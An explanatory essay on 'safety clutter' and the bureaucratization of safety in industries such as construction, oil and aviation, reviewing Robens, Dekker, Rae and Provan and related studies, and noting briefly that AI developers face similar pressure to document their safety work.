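# Safety clutter and the bureaucratization of safety, in hazardous industries and at AI developers

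## The claim that safety has become bureaucratic

The bureaucratization of safety is the growth of written rules, specialist departments, record-keeping and formal proof of compliance in how companies protect people from accidents. It has accelerated since the 1970s in industries such as oil, construction and aviation. Some safety scientists argue that part of this activity no longer protects anyone. They call that part safety clutter, meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer.

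The supplier safety questionnaire is a typical example of suspected safety clutter. A company with a leaking roof, for instance, sends one to every firm that bids for the repair. Sidney Dekker, in *Employees* (2014), quotes a complaint that these questionnaires keep getting more complex and that each calls for different information. Some clients also send the supplier to an outside assessor, who charges one fee for the assessment and another for annual membership. A roofer with six clients may therefore describe the same ladders, training records and accident book six times. If nobody at the client company reads the answers to decide whether to reject a bidder, the roofer loses a day on site and the roof is no safer to work on.

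The critique is that some safety activity does not reduce risk and can crowd out activity that does. For example, a supervisor filling in observation cards has less time to inspect the scaffold. The critique does not imply that rules are useless or that firms should stop writing things down. A questionnaire can reduce risk by leading a client to reject a contractor with no trained riggers. Documents can also have legitimate uses besides prevention, such as providing evidence for a court or an insurer, but it is a problem when managers mistake producing that evidence for preventing accidents.

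Companies that train the most capable AI models now write safety policies, test reports and risk assessments, and are developing these in a few years, where older industries took decades. Regulators, customers and the public read these documents, so the developers face the same pressure to prove safety that critics blame for clutter in other industries.

### The basic terms

A safety management system is an organization's documented set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, checks and reviews for safety. At a chemical plant where workers sometimes climb into empty storage tanks to clean them, the system would name the manager responsible for tank cleaning, contain a written assessment of the hazards (most importantly, bad air) and set a date for reviewing both.

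A procedure is the written sequence of steps for a task, for example closing off the pipes, testing the air, getting a signed permit, and posting a colleague at the hatch. An audit is a planned check of whether the organization does what its system requires, or whether the system meets an outside standard. The auditor might pull forty old permits and look for missing signatures. Any problem is recorded as a finding, and the plant must then make the change the finding requires, called a corrective action.

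A safety case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The plant's operator would have to explain why the tank will not rupture or leak in service and support each claim with a test result or calculation, so that a sceptical reader could find the weakest part of the argument.

All of these documents describe work as imagined by the procedure's writer, which can differ from work as done by the crew. For example, the writer pictured one entry into the tank, with one air test and one permit. The crew goes in and out eight times in a shift because the hose keeps snagging, and each time somebody has to decide whether to test the air again. An auditor who reads only the permits will not learn about this. Dekker advises managers not to call such a gap a violation straight away, since the workers may be finishing the design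 of an imperfect procedure. That is good advice for an investigator, but the gap alone does not show whether the crew is right. A crew that skips the air test may be adapting sensibly or may be at risk of suffocation.

### How safety became an administrative function

Much of today's internal safety paperwork traces back to a committee that thought there were too many rules. In May 1970 the British government asked Lord Robens, who ran the nationalised coal industry, to review safety at work. Robens and colleagues (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, put the toll at about 1,000 deaths and half a million injuries a year, and suspected that progress had levelled off. They counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them. Some dealt with trades that had almost vanished, such as cutting files by hand. Several witnesses said that having so much law had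 become counter-productive, and the committee agreed.

Their evidence included a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors monitored 140 construction sites for six months. The inspectors attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents in that time to clear breaches of regulations. This is weaker evidence against the rules than it looks, because the count could not include accidents that compliance had prevented. But it does show that most of the accidents that still happened arose from work habits, untidy sites and human error, which the rules did not cover.

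The Robens committee also believed that people had learned to think of safety as a matter of detailed rules from outside, and that the resulting apathy was the most important single cause of accidents at work. It proposed "a more effectively self-regulating system", which looked much like today's safety management systems. Firms would assess their hazards methodically, carry out safety audits, issue permits for dangerous access and clear new equipment before use. Every employer with more than a handful of workers (the committee suggested ten) would have a legal duty to put its safety policy in writing, and directors would publish accident statistics in their annual reports.

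The committee had seen such methods at one firm it visited, which ran audits, clearance certificates and monthly safety meetings and had an accident rate about one-fifth of its industry's. The firm also had a keen board and paid new recruits a bonus for passing a safety test, so it is unclear how much the certificates contributed. The committee was warier of specialist safety staff. It noted that when the law requires a firm to appoint a safety officer, other people sometimes behave as though safety has become less their responsibility.

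The small number of inspectors also favoured self-regulation. In the House of Lords debate on the report, recorded in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, one speaker cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or more than 300 factories each. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. *Accidents and Apathy*, by the historian Christopher Sirrs, explains that the Act set goals and left employers considerable freedom in how to meet them, but also required them to evaluate their own risks, a duty that came to include written assessments.

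Sirrs records early critics of the Robens report who called the shared interest of employers and workers in safety a dangerous myth, and later critics who saw the report as a blueprint for deregulation. Others thought its talk of apathy blamed the injured. In *Reflections on Robens*, Ashton (2022) responds that the committee told employers to examine their own attitudes first. The critics mainly worried that there would be too little outside enforcement, and hardly anyone in the 1970s complained that firms would regulate themselves too much.

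Replacing detailed safety rules with general goals can increase a firm's paperwork. If a rule requires a guard on a machine, an inspector can check by looking at the machine. When the law sets only a general goal, the firm has to decide what is enough and then show that it decided well, usually with a document. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in Norwegian fish farming and coastal transport, where companies' internal rules multiplied after the state stepped back from detailed rules. The paper traced the growth to the demand that safety systems be auditable, managers' fear of liability and the habits of auditors. Two industries in one country are not enough to establish a general pattern, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to those industries.

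Customers and standards bodies then added their own demands. Companies that contract out dangerous work want some assurance about people they do not supervise, so they ask for injury rates or for proof that the contractor has a management system. The roofer's questionnaire is an example of this practice, which the trade calls prequalification. A certificate against a recognised standard gives the same assurance, and the contractor can show it to any customer. According to figures Dekker cites, the number of companies with certified occupational safety systems across 116 countries rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009.

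He also cites a count by a writer named Townsend, in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008 while the regulations interpreting and applying them grew a hundredfold. The second figure may be unreliable. Britain already had nearly 500 sets of safety regulations in 1972, so if Townsend was counting British law from a comparable base, the total would have reached around 50,000.

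### Dekker's paper of 2014

The best-known statement of the critique is *The bureaucratization of safety* (Dekker, 2014), published in the journal *Safety Science*. Dekker is a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane, Australia, and founded its Safety Science Innovation Lab. He studied psychology and has a doctorate in cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and complex machinery work together. His *Employees*, published the same year for safety practitioners, makes much of the same argument with more examples.

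Dekker uses "bureaucratization" to mean that administrators, who do not necessarily represent an organization's members, govern how the means it devotes to safety relate to the ends it pursues. Its features are hierarchy, specialization, division of labour and formal rules. It also brings what Dekker calls bureaucratic accountability, in which managers must account for the safety performance of the unit, team or site they are responsible for, and safety becomes something they can measure and report to their superiors.

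Dekker names four drivers of bureaucratization. The obvious one is regulation. Liability and insurance arrangements reward firms that can produce records. Outsourcing spreads work over chains of contractors, which clients can hardly oversee except through forms and figures. Surveillance and data storage technology has made it easy to collect numbers that somebody must then tabulate, check and explain. Dekker also cites a moral commitment to stop killing and injuring people at work, so he does not attribute all of the bureaucratization to self-interest.

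Dekker credits bureaucratization with reducing harm and increasing standardization, transparency and control. Rules save time, spare people from solving the same problem twice and make clear who does what. But he objects to what he calls secondary effects, which run counter to the original goals.

Dekker argues that each new safety initiative brings a smaller return. He quotes the safety researcher René Amalberti, who says that aviation authorities were adding more than 200 policies, rules and pieces of guidance a year while the accident rate stayed flat. Nobody dared remove any rules because nobody knew which ones safety depended on. The flat rate could mean that the new rules were useless, or that they offset new hazards. Dekker also cites a construction study that used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives its judgments over several rounds. The panel ranked written safety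 plans, record-keeping and emergency planning among the least worthwhile measures. Dekker concludes that having them makes no real difference to safety, but a ranking of expert opinions is not enough evidence for that.

He also lists bureaucratic entrepreneurism and pettiness. Bureaucratic entrepreneurism is the tendency of safety departments, and the consultants, trainers and accreditors around them, to generate demand for their own services. The companion article illustrates pettiness with an Australian wildlife surveyor who must wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with steel-capped boots and long sleeves buttoned at the wrist.

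A more serious problem is the inability to predict unexpected events. Dekker argues that in industries with very few accidents, the big ones grow out of normal work, through small adjustments and workarounds that no one thinks to report and that incident counts will miss. Structural secrecy makes this worse, because division of labour and hierarchy can keep what one department knows about a hazard from the people who could act on it. His example is BP, which warned in 2008 that it had too many risk processes and that they had become too cumbersome to manage. Two years later its Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The warning is strong evidence that the company itself saw the problem, but it doesn't show whether simpler processes would have prevented the blowout.

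Managers who are held responsible for an injury rate can lower it by preventing injuries, but they can also play "numbers games" by discouraging reports, reclassifying cases and giving injured workers light duties so that no lost day is recorded. In support, Dekker cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found that fatalities were higher when reported incident rates were lower (a correlation of −0.82). He suggests that bosses who do not want bad news get fewer reports and more fatal accidents. That is plausible, but the correlation could have other causes, and the researchers were not measuring bureaucracy.

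Safety rules can also create new dangers. The surveyor in hat and sleeves is more likely to suffer heat stroke. Dekker also repeats an observation that in emergencies such as the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, people who break the rules may live while those who obey them die. These cases are extreme, and they leave out the people whom similar rules kept alive on ordinary days. The last effects on his list are a loss of freedom, diversity and creativity among staff, and less innovation, including in ways of controlling risk.

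Dekker bases the paper's argument on existing literature. He gathered findings of very uneven strength from aviation, construction, oil and sociology, and arranged them into a pattern. He did not measure how long people spend on safety documents or compare sites that have many with sites that have few. The findings point to a set of mechanisms, each of which has probably operated somewhere. Evidence of this kind can't show how common the mechanisms are, or how much harm they do compared with the harm that formal safety management prevents.

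Dekker and Pitzer (2015) trace the pattern to the sociologist Max Weber, in whose time people already knew that bureaucracies produce side effects contrary to their aims because of their attachment to rationality, hierarchy and quantification. They also call the safety profession part of the problem of stalled progress. In 2014 Dekker proposed a mild remedy, a balance between safety that the bureaucracy controls and safety that workers manage. In a later book, he called for "Safety Anarchists" who trust people more than process. Dekker is an advocate as well as a scholar, and his choice of examples reflects his advocacy.

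Andrew (Drew) Rae and David Provan, two researchers connected with the same group at Griffith, have called for more empirical safety research. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), they and their colleagues argue that their discipline is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. They want researchers to mainly study work rather than accidents, and to describe it before prescribing changes to it. For the bureaucracy critique, that means observing what people do when they carry out safety work, including auditing and filling in forms.

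## Safety work and the safety of work

To tell whether a safety activity is clutter, one has to separate the activity from its result. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines safety work as activities whose main purpose is managing safety, such as audits, risk assessments and training, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury while the organization does its main job. A company that does a great deal of safety work can therefore still injure people, and a careful crew can go for years without an accident despite having hardly any paperwork.

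### From activity to outcome

Rae and Provan explained the idea to Australian workplace inspectors in a talk called *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020). Rae began with the things that directly affect whether a job injures someone: the environment and its equipment, the people nearby, the way the worker does the task, and the tools. Safety work can prevent an injury only by changing one of these, and most of it does so through several steps. An induction for new staff, for example, works only if it changes what workers know, they act differently on site as a result, and the new behaviour is safer than the old.

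Any of these steps can fail. Many Australian contractors write a safe work method statement, which sets out how they will carry out a hazardous job. One manager may believe that the statement changes how the crew works, while another may object that nobody reads it. They disagree about facts, and asking the crew what the statement contains could help settle the question.

Rae and Provan also argue that prevention is only part of the reason people do safety work. They call it "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior" and class it as institutional work, organization theory's term for the effort people put into creating and maintaining accepted ways of doing things. For example, if an inspector asks whether a site is safe, its manager can show a completed audit but not the injuries that didn't happen. Rae and Provan argue that records of safety work come to take the place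 of proof of safety because hardly anyone can measure safety directly.

In the model, the same activity can both impress an inspector and prevent an injury, so calling it a "performance" does not mean it is fake. Rae told the inspectors that some safety work makes a big difference, but he complained that people can rarely identify which assessment or meeting did so.

### Four kinds of safety work

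The model sorts safety work into four types by purpose. Social safety work affirms that the organization values and achieves safety. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets and follows rules. Physical safety work changes the work environment.

A common piece of social safety work is the "safety moment", in which someone opens a meeting with a short remark or story about safety. Rae says he has never met anyone who seriously believes that safety moments make people safer. He explains that managers will make decisions in the same meeting that trade safety against other aims, and that the safety moment lets them treat safety as the top priority for five minutes and show that they care about it. A safety moment could conceivably prevent an accident. For example, a foreman who describes his own near miss might encourage an apprentice to report a cracked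 ladder. But most stories will be about something else, and even in this case several people would have to respond in the right way before anyone replaced the ladder.

In a Take 5, a brief hazard check before a task, demonstrated safety work can accompany something useful. Rae points out that a crew might do the check because it helps, but writes it down to show someone later. The check may reveal a live cable. The written record can't protect that crew once the job is over, but it could protect the next one if a supervisor reads a month of records and notices that the same cable keeps appearing. The prospect of an inspection might also make a crew do a check it would otherwise skip.

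Administrative safety work includes writing procedures, updating risk registers and collecting data for the management system. Provan once came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop, and it is hard to see which injury it would prevent. A permit for entering a storage tank is also administrative, but it can save a life by making somebody test the air. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, describe how a breach of the rules also gives workers grounds for stopping a job. An uneasy worker may find it hard to argue with a foreman, but can point to a missing permit. Pointing to a breach would presumably not work on a site with so many rules that every job breaks a few.

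An example of physical safety work is putting supports in a three-metre trench so that the walls can't collapse on the people inside. The supports hold back the soil even if workers forget their safety induction. Safety specialists use a ranking called the hierarchy of controls, which places measures that remove a hazard above measures that rely on people behaving correctly. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of the hierarchy in healthcare, notes that it ranks measures by their presumed effectiveness. Physical measures can also fail, for instance when operators remove a machine guard because it blocks their work.

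The four kinds of safety work classify activities by purpose. To judge whether an activity is useful or clutter, a manager still has to trace the steps from it to the hazard, whether or not it is physical safety work.

### Why safety work survives without evidence

*Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers a general explanation of why organizations keep structures that nobody has shown to work. It argues that organizations adopt the departments, policies and procedures that society regards as proper. Doing so wins them legitimacy, which brings resources and helps them survive. These structures often fit the daily work badly, but an organization that openly dropped them would lose support, even though it would work less well if it enforced them strictly.

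Meyer and Rowan used the term "decoupling" for the usual solution, in which an organization keeps its formal structure on display but lets people work as they see fit. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely because they might expose the gap between the formal structure and the work, and everyone assumes that others are acting in good faith. Managers don't have to be cynical for this to happen. Decoupling also gives people little reason to find out whether a practice works, which may be part of why Rae and colleagues find so little empirical progress in safety science.

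Some of what Provan and Rae report fits this account closely. Rae says that companies in some design industries have one team of safety staff to manage compliance and another to manage safety. Construction firms tell him that they must continue with activities they consider a waste of time because the Federal Safety Commissioner expects them. Builders need the commissioner's accreditation for Australian government contracts. In a discussion that Jon Harper-Slade started on a New Zealand safety forum, the consultant Susan Edwards describes companies that make sure all their chemical data sheets are less than five years old, but whose workers do not know what long-term harm the chemicals can do.

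Safety work can also persist because it reassures the people who do it. On their podcast, *The Safety of Work*, Rae and Provan discuss Pomeroy and Pilbeam's (2025) research on how safety professionals interpret injury rates. Rae concludes that injury rates do not work objectively and that people keep using them for their symbolic meaning.

Decoupling explains why a useless practice might survive, but useful practices win legitimacy too. The tank-entry permit would impress inspectors whether or not it prevented suffocation. So when a practice survives without evidence that it works, that is a reason to examine it, not proof that it is useless. Decoupling can also be harmless, as when a worker ignores the 26 pages and sprays the weeds sensibly. It becomes dangerous when somebody far from the job relies on a document to judge whether the job is safe.

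### What safety professionals do all day

If the model is right, people employed to prevent injuries should spend much of their time on other things. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) examined this in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals monthly for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing in the field. The team then tried to identify each task's objective and sorted the tasks into the four kinds.

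The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work. The researchers reported finding no work directed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and they did not use safety science to guide their practice. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives came first.

That last finding may help explain why they did so little physical safety work, which the study describes as organizationally challenging. A safety adviser can update a risk register alone, but usually needs a manager's consent and budget to replace a machine. *Benefactor or burden* (2018), an interview study by the same three researchers at an energy company, described a related difficulty, in which safety professionals were caught between relying on personal influence and relying on formal authority.

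The study covered twelve people, too few to represent a profession. The researchers also chose the four categories in advance, and two of the researchers had invented them, so the study can't show that this is the best way to divide up safety work. Other people in these organizations may have been reducing physical risk. A study of safety professionals' tasks would not include engineers who design out a hazard or supervisors who move a crew away from a crumbling trench. The finding is still a problem for companies that see their safety department as the people who make work safe.

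### Documents that stand in for controls

A plan can describe a control that does not exist. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied extreme cases, which he called "fantasy documents". They included plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill off Alaska, evacuating part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and carrying on after a nuclear war. The planners had little or no experience of what they were planning for, so they likened it to something familiar. A planner might treat a huge spill as a bigger version of the small spills that crews had cleaned up before.

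Clarke argued that such plans mainly serve to persuade regulators and the public that experts have a danger under control, so that a company can ship its oil or apply for its licence. The planners may well believe the plan themselves. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the spilled oil. Persuasion failed on Long Island, where county and state authorities refused to cooperate with the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant, and the plant never went into commercial operation.

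Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) describe a more everyday version in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*. They use the term "enabling device" for a document that lets work begin by overcoming an organizational obstacle, such as a contract requirement. For example, a client might require a contractor to submit a lifting plan before using a crane. The contractor changes the date on the plan from its last job, an administrator at the client's office notes that a plan has arrived, and the lift goes ahead without anyone having checked whether the ground will bear the crane.

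The contractor in this example may be worse off than one with no plan. Someone might have worried about the ground if the plan had not let everybody believe that somebody else had dealt with it. This is false assurance, which is confidence that a risk is controlled, based on evidence that does not show it.

Hutchinson and his co-authors explain how a document can acquire this power. A highly symbolic plan becomes more speculative than functional, and putting assumptions on paper makes them appear more real. Writing the plan also satisfies people's need to solve a problem without their having to solve it. Eventually the organization manages the document instead of the problem. Provan gave the inspectors the example of an apprentice who sits in the truck completing the Take 5 form while the rest of the crew sets up the job. The apprentice then collects everyone's initials and puts the form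 back in the truck.

The 2022 paper is theoretical, so it shows how documents could increase risk but not how often they do. Requiring a document before work starts also has an advantage, because it is easier to refuse permission before the crane arrives than after. If an engineer at the client's office had read the plan, asked about the ground and been able to stop the lift, the same requirement could have prevented an accident.

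### Is the rest waste?

Rae and Provan argue that safety work may be necessary for people to make sense of safety in an uncertain world, even when it prevents no injuries and only satisfies a court, an insurer or an anxious public. An organization that did no safety work would be unable to convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and they would then prevent it from carrying on its core business. On this view, the roofer fills in a sixth questionnaire because it is required to get work.

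Rae was more critical when he spoke to the inspectors in 2020. He said that time and attention for safety are limited, and described supervisors who once spent the whole day with their crews and now spend half of it preparing paperwork for the next day. He also said that workers who see a lot of activity meant only to protect the company stop believing managers who say something really is important for safety.

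These positions are compatible, because the same paperwork can be necessary for the firm and wasteful for society. A contractor can't refuse a document that its regulator demands, but the regulator could ask for something else. Rae suggested that inspectors could accept a worker's spoken account of the risks on site instead of a written assessment. He admitted that lighter regulation may not reduce the total burden, since auditors and standards bodies tend to take over when regulators withdraw. Both speakers would keep firm requirements for high-risk work. Provan's examples were harnesses for work at five metres, air tests in confined spaces and supports in deep trenches.

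Rae went too far when he told the inspectors that demanding a written risk assessment is damaging if there is no evidence that it improves the management of risk. A lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has done a good study. To show damage, one would also need to know what the supervisor would have done with the time, and whether the crew would have considered the risks without having to write them down.

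*Smoke screen safety*, a critical commentary published on the website SafetyRisk, rejects the model. The critic argues that accepting the four kinds means accepting Rae and Provan's assumptions about what safety is. The critic sees safety as helping people tackle risk and dealing ethically with them in the way they work, rather than as any of the four kinds.

The objection is partly a dispute about a word, and a model of what organizations do in the name of safety doesn't have to describe what they ought to do. But when an experienced fitter talks a nervous apprentice through a dangerous job, the help may prevent an injury even though it doesn't change equipment, follow a rule or impress outsiders. Rae and Provan could call this operational work and point out that having capable people nearby matters for the safety of work. Their four kinds of safety work would then leave out some of the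 most valuable help that workers get.

Harper-Slade argues in a thread that safety professionals should prioritize physical safety work and that paperwork is the least effective way to control a hazard. In the discussion there, Edwards raises the more practical objection that workers who handle chemicals sometimes know too little to recognize the risks they are taking, and that informing them is the work that protects them. She is sure that safety documents save lives, provided there are not so many that the important information gets lost.

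## How safety clutter accumulates

Companies end up with too many safety documents because people add them one at a time, usually for a sensible reason, and seldom remove any. Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker described this process in the 2018 paper that introduced the term "safety clutter" for safety work that does not make operations safer.

The paper draws on observations that researchers in Rae's group made during other studies. Rae told the podcast Safety Labs by Slice that they had spent weeks or months at a time inside companies, watching people work and sitting in on managers' meetings. They pooled their observations, looked for patterns, and presented their tentative conclusions to safety practitioners to see which ones drew objections. This is a reasonable way to find mechanisms that recur in several companies, but it can't show how much of a company's safety work is clutter, and a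 practitioner who recognizes a story has not confirmed the explanation that comes with it. Rae says the evidence is weakest on whether clutter does active harm, as opposed to annoying people.

### Duplication, generalization and over-specification

Duplication means doing several similar things that serve the same purpose and add nothing to each other. On one project, a subcontractor's worker had to sit through five inductions before reaching the site. The client and the contractor each gave a general induction and a project induction, and the site had its own.

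Rae explains how reasonable people end up with five inductions. The client has to show an auditor that everyone has had the client's induction, and the contractor has to do the same for its own. A project manager notices that the general induction leaves out some of the project's hazards and writes a specific one, but can't drop the general one because of the audit. A company rule then requires every induction to cover the same ten topics, so the new one repeats them.

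Generalization means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense. Rae heard of a manager who had to confirm that a site complied with all ten of the company's essential safety rules, including the one on working at height. Nobody there was working at height, so he asked someone to put up a ladder. In another case, a rule requiring certain training for everyone on a hazardous site also covered its office cleaners. The company could have exempted them, but might then have needed a risk assessment to prove that they never entered the dangerous area.

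Over-specification means writing down a task in more detail than it needs. Every procedure leaves some steps out, because a complete list would never end. When something goes wrong, someone adds the missing step, and after enough mishaps the procedure covers all of them. Then a crew with a slightly different job has to use it. Rae's example is a vehicle check that requires drivers to confirm that the fuel cap is on. The driver of an electric car must either make a false entry or look for a cap that doesn't exist.

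### Why adding is easier than removing

These mechanisms share an underlying imbalance: safety work is easier to add than to remove. Rae first noticed this when a general manager for safety complained to him about the Take 5 hazard check. Rae could not understand why the manager didn't abolish it. The manager could have introduced the check on a whim, without evidence that it would work, but to remove it he needed the board's approval and evidence that it did not work.

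The manager also had more to fear from removing the check than from keeping it. If a worker had an accident the month after it was removed, people would ask why the manager had cancelled a safety check. If the manager kept the check and the accident happened anyway, hardly anyone would ask what the crew could have done with the time. Some caution about removal is sensible, since a step that looks pointless may guard against something rare. But the same caution would justify asking for evidence before adding a step, which companies seldom do.

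Organizations also have many more occasions to add safety work than to remove it. Accident investigations lead to recommendations and audits lead to corrective actions, and both usually create more work. Rae knows of one famous exception, the Hidden report on the Clapham Junction rail accident in London, which he says named the accumulation of railway rules as one of the causes. Even an ordinary report can grow as it moves up the hierarchy, because each manager who reads it wants to add something.

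People often say they keep paperwork for legal protection. Rae, who points out that he is not a lawyer, doubts that it provides much. He argues that after an accident, a regulator that wants to prosecute will usually succeed, and that evidence that the company filled in forms only to protect itself makes things worse. He suspects that "legal reasons" is often a more acceptable way of saying that people fear criticism or want to reassure themselves that they decided correctly. This would explain why people write risk assessments after making the decisions the assessments are supposed to inform. They will keep writing them as long as they believe the documents protect them, whether or not a court would agree.

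Psychologists have found that people tend to improve things by adding to them, even when they have no board or regulator to worry about. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people improve things. In one, described in Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 197 people on a university campus could earn a dollar by fixing a Lego structure. Its roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar, and they had to keep it from falling on a figurine. Each piece they added would cost them ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the pillar. Of the 98 people who weren't told that removing pieces was free, 40 did this, compared with 60 of the 99 who were told.

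The hint seems to have reminded people of an option that hadn't occurred to them. It gave them no new information, since both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them, as Adams explained in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*. In other experiments, people were more likely to miss good subtractions when they had to do a second task at the same time, and less likely after some practice. The one replication listed in FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* also supported the result, with participants proposing 1,155 additions and 297 subtractions.

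Adams and colleagues suggest that this habit may be one reason why institutions struggle with red tape, though they did not test it in institutions. It could well explain why an investigator who finds a confusing procedure writes another one instead of shortening it. It explains less about the Take 5, since the general manager had already thought of removing it. His problem was closer to one that Hal Arkes, who studies decision-making, described to Science News, which is that leaders make friends by adding people and money, while cutting has "serious downsides".

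The preference for adding may also depend on the task. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary *Nature* published alongside the experiments, notes that people imagining how an event could have turned out differently tend to undo something they did rather than add something they failed to do. An accident investigator might similarly wish that the worker had not opened the valve, and still add a rule against opening it.

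### What the imbalance does over time

A simple model illustrates how much the rate of removal matters. The model is not a published result, and its numbers do not describe any real company.

Suppose a company starts with no safety requirements. Each year it retires 2% of its existing requirements and adds 12 new ones. After ten years it has about 110. The total levels off at 600, because 2% of 600 is 12. A company that adds 12 a year but retires 10% has about 78 after ten years and levels off at 120.

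If a company adds *a* requirements a year and retires a share *r* of its existing ones each year, it has (*a*/*r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*) requirements after *t* years, and the total levels off at *a*/*r*. The table includes a company that retires only 2% of its requirements a year but adds half as many new ones.

| Added each year | Share retired each year | After 10 years | After 30 years | Levels off at |
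|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 110 | 273 | 600 |
| 12 | 10% | 78 | 115 | 120 |
| 6 | 2% | 55 | 136 | 300 |

After ten years, the first two companies differ by only 32 requirements, so a manager at the first might not see a problem. After thirty years, the first has more than twice as many as the second and is not yet halfway to its limit. Adding fewer requirements, as the third company does, works faster than retiring more. The third company has the shortest list for about 22 years, after which the second, which retires 10%, has the shortest.

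Many of the 600 requirements in the model may be useful, so the total is not a measure of clutter. The model also assumes that the company adds the same number of requirements every year. If each requirement led to audits, and the audits led to more requirements, the total could grow faster and might never level off.

Rae now puts more hope in limiting additions, partly because he has seen companies keep activities that trials had shown to be ineffective. He told Safety Labs by Slice that accident investigators should report what they found and which problem needs solving, but should not recommend a solution. The company would then compare and test possible changes, as it would with any other investment. This would filter out some bad ideas, but companies should not wait for such tests before replacing a missing machine guard.

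### Light regulation and heavy internal rules

Some of the pressure to add safety rules comes from outside the company, even when the law requires little. In the Norwegian industries that Størkersen and colleagues studied, the government required only that companies have safety management systems suited to their operations, but the companies' own rules multiplied and included procedures that did not fit the work.

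Suppose the law requires a fish farm to manage the risk of people falling into the water but doesn't say how. The manager can't be sure that a good routine on the boats will satisfy anyone, so the manager writes it down. An auditor, who can check a document more easily than a crew's judgment, asks for a procedure for each type of boat. The manager agrees because refusing would look bad after an accident. Nobody in government asked for the extra procedures. Størkersen and colleagues conclude that light regulation leads to more procedures when companies also face other demands for accountability, such as those of the market, and when people inside and around the company gain from producing more rules.

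Rae says the structure and index of safety manuals are also plainly designed for auditors. When his group has checked who opens the electronic files, it has mostly found safety departments preparing for an audit. But he warns that some outside demands are imaginary. Companies have often told him that they keep a document because the regulator wants it, while the regulator has told him that it does not. Someone may once have asked for a form, and people later retell the request as a prosecution that nobody now at the company can remember.

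In *Safety after neoliberalism* (2020), Dekker places these pressures in the political context of neoliberalism, by which he means the arrangements dominant since the 1980s that favour privatization, free markets and deregulation. He argues that deregulation moved rule-making, documentation and inspection into companies and the contracts between them, without reducing the amount. In one Western country, according to a 2014 report he cites, about 60% of rules came from industry and 40% from government.

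He also quotes an anthropologist's account of coal mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. Veteran miners remembered the late 1970s as joyfully free of bureaucracy, when managers and operators worked out together how to do things. As the mines became established and other companies bought them, more policies came from the boardroom, and the most significant were about safety.

This evidence supports the claim that firms write many of their own rules, but it is weaker evidence of why they do. The 60% figure is a share at one point in time, so it does not show that the total grew or that deregulation made it grow. The miners were remembering mines when they were new, and any organization needs more rules once it has more people and several shifts. Dekker acknowledges that few studies look directly at safety management under other political arrangements, so there is little to compare these cases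 with.

### Causes that reinforce each other

Many of these pressures occur together on construction sites. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry, nine from contractors and the rest from clients, regulators, unions, an employer association and a consultancy. The researchers identified ten causes of clutter and sorted them into three levels.

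The contextual level covers the conditions in which a company works: overlapping regulations and certification schemes, inconsistent demands from clients, and layers of subcontracting across the industry. One contractor had nine audits in 20 days. It also described working for five builders and adding five things to its documents for each, which left it with 25 additions and documents 20 pages long.

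At the system-response level, companies protect themselves against these conditions by writing defensive documents and shifting blame to workers. They get workers to sign procedures so that, after an accident, they can point to the step a worker missed. Lingard reports in *What is safety clutter, really?* that participants thought the legal protection from such paperwork was largely illusory, and Rae takes a similar view.

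The remaining five causes come from how companies run their systems day to day. Companies misread what a regulation is for, add material without reviewing what is already there, give people too little time to fill in forms properly, and fail to consult workers. Safety departments also produce documents to justify their existence. A union representative pointed out that the regulations require a safe work method statement only for high-risk construction work, but companies also write them for parking the car and walking to the gate. A consultant said that "by trying to cover everything, we cover nothing," and described statements that start small, gain material after every incident and reach 50 pages.

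Causes at different levels can reinforce each other. Perhaps the study's clearest account of clutter producing more clutter came from an employer representative, who described method statements of 60 to 90 pages that nobody read and said that companies had responded by adding a Take 5. This new check was meant to do what the method statements no longer did, but companies kept the method statements as well.

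Another contractor described how duplication could lead to an accident. The company repeated its requirements for working at height in so many documents that one change in the law could require 20 updates. If someone missed one or two, crews would receive conflicting instructions and do the same job differently.

Eighteen interviews can't show which causes matter most, and the people interviewed tended to blame other groups. Contractors complained about clients' auditors, while a union representative blamed safety departments. The study's funders included large contractors and a regulator, which also have an interest in which causes it identifies. All the groups agreed that clutter is a problem, but they might not agree on which documents to remove.

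The study's publisher, the Safety and Health Innovation Network (SHINe) at RMIT University in Melbourne, concludes that clutter builds up through interactions between organizations. A contractor that shortens its forms gains little if its clients still demand the long version. SHINe has since completed a process-mapping tool to help companies identify clutter together.

### Eleven types of clutter

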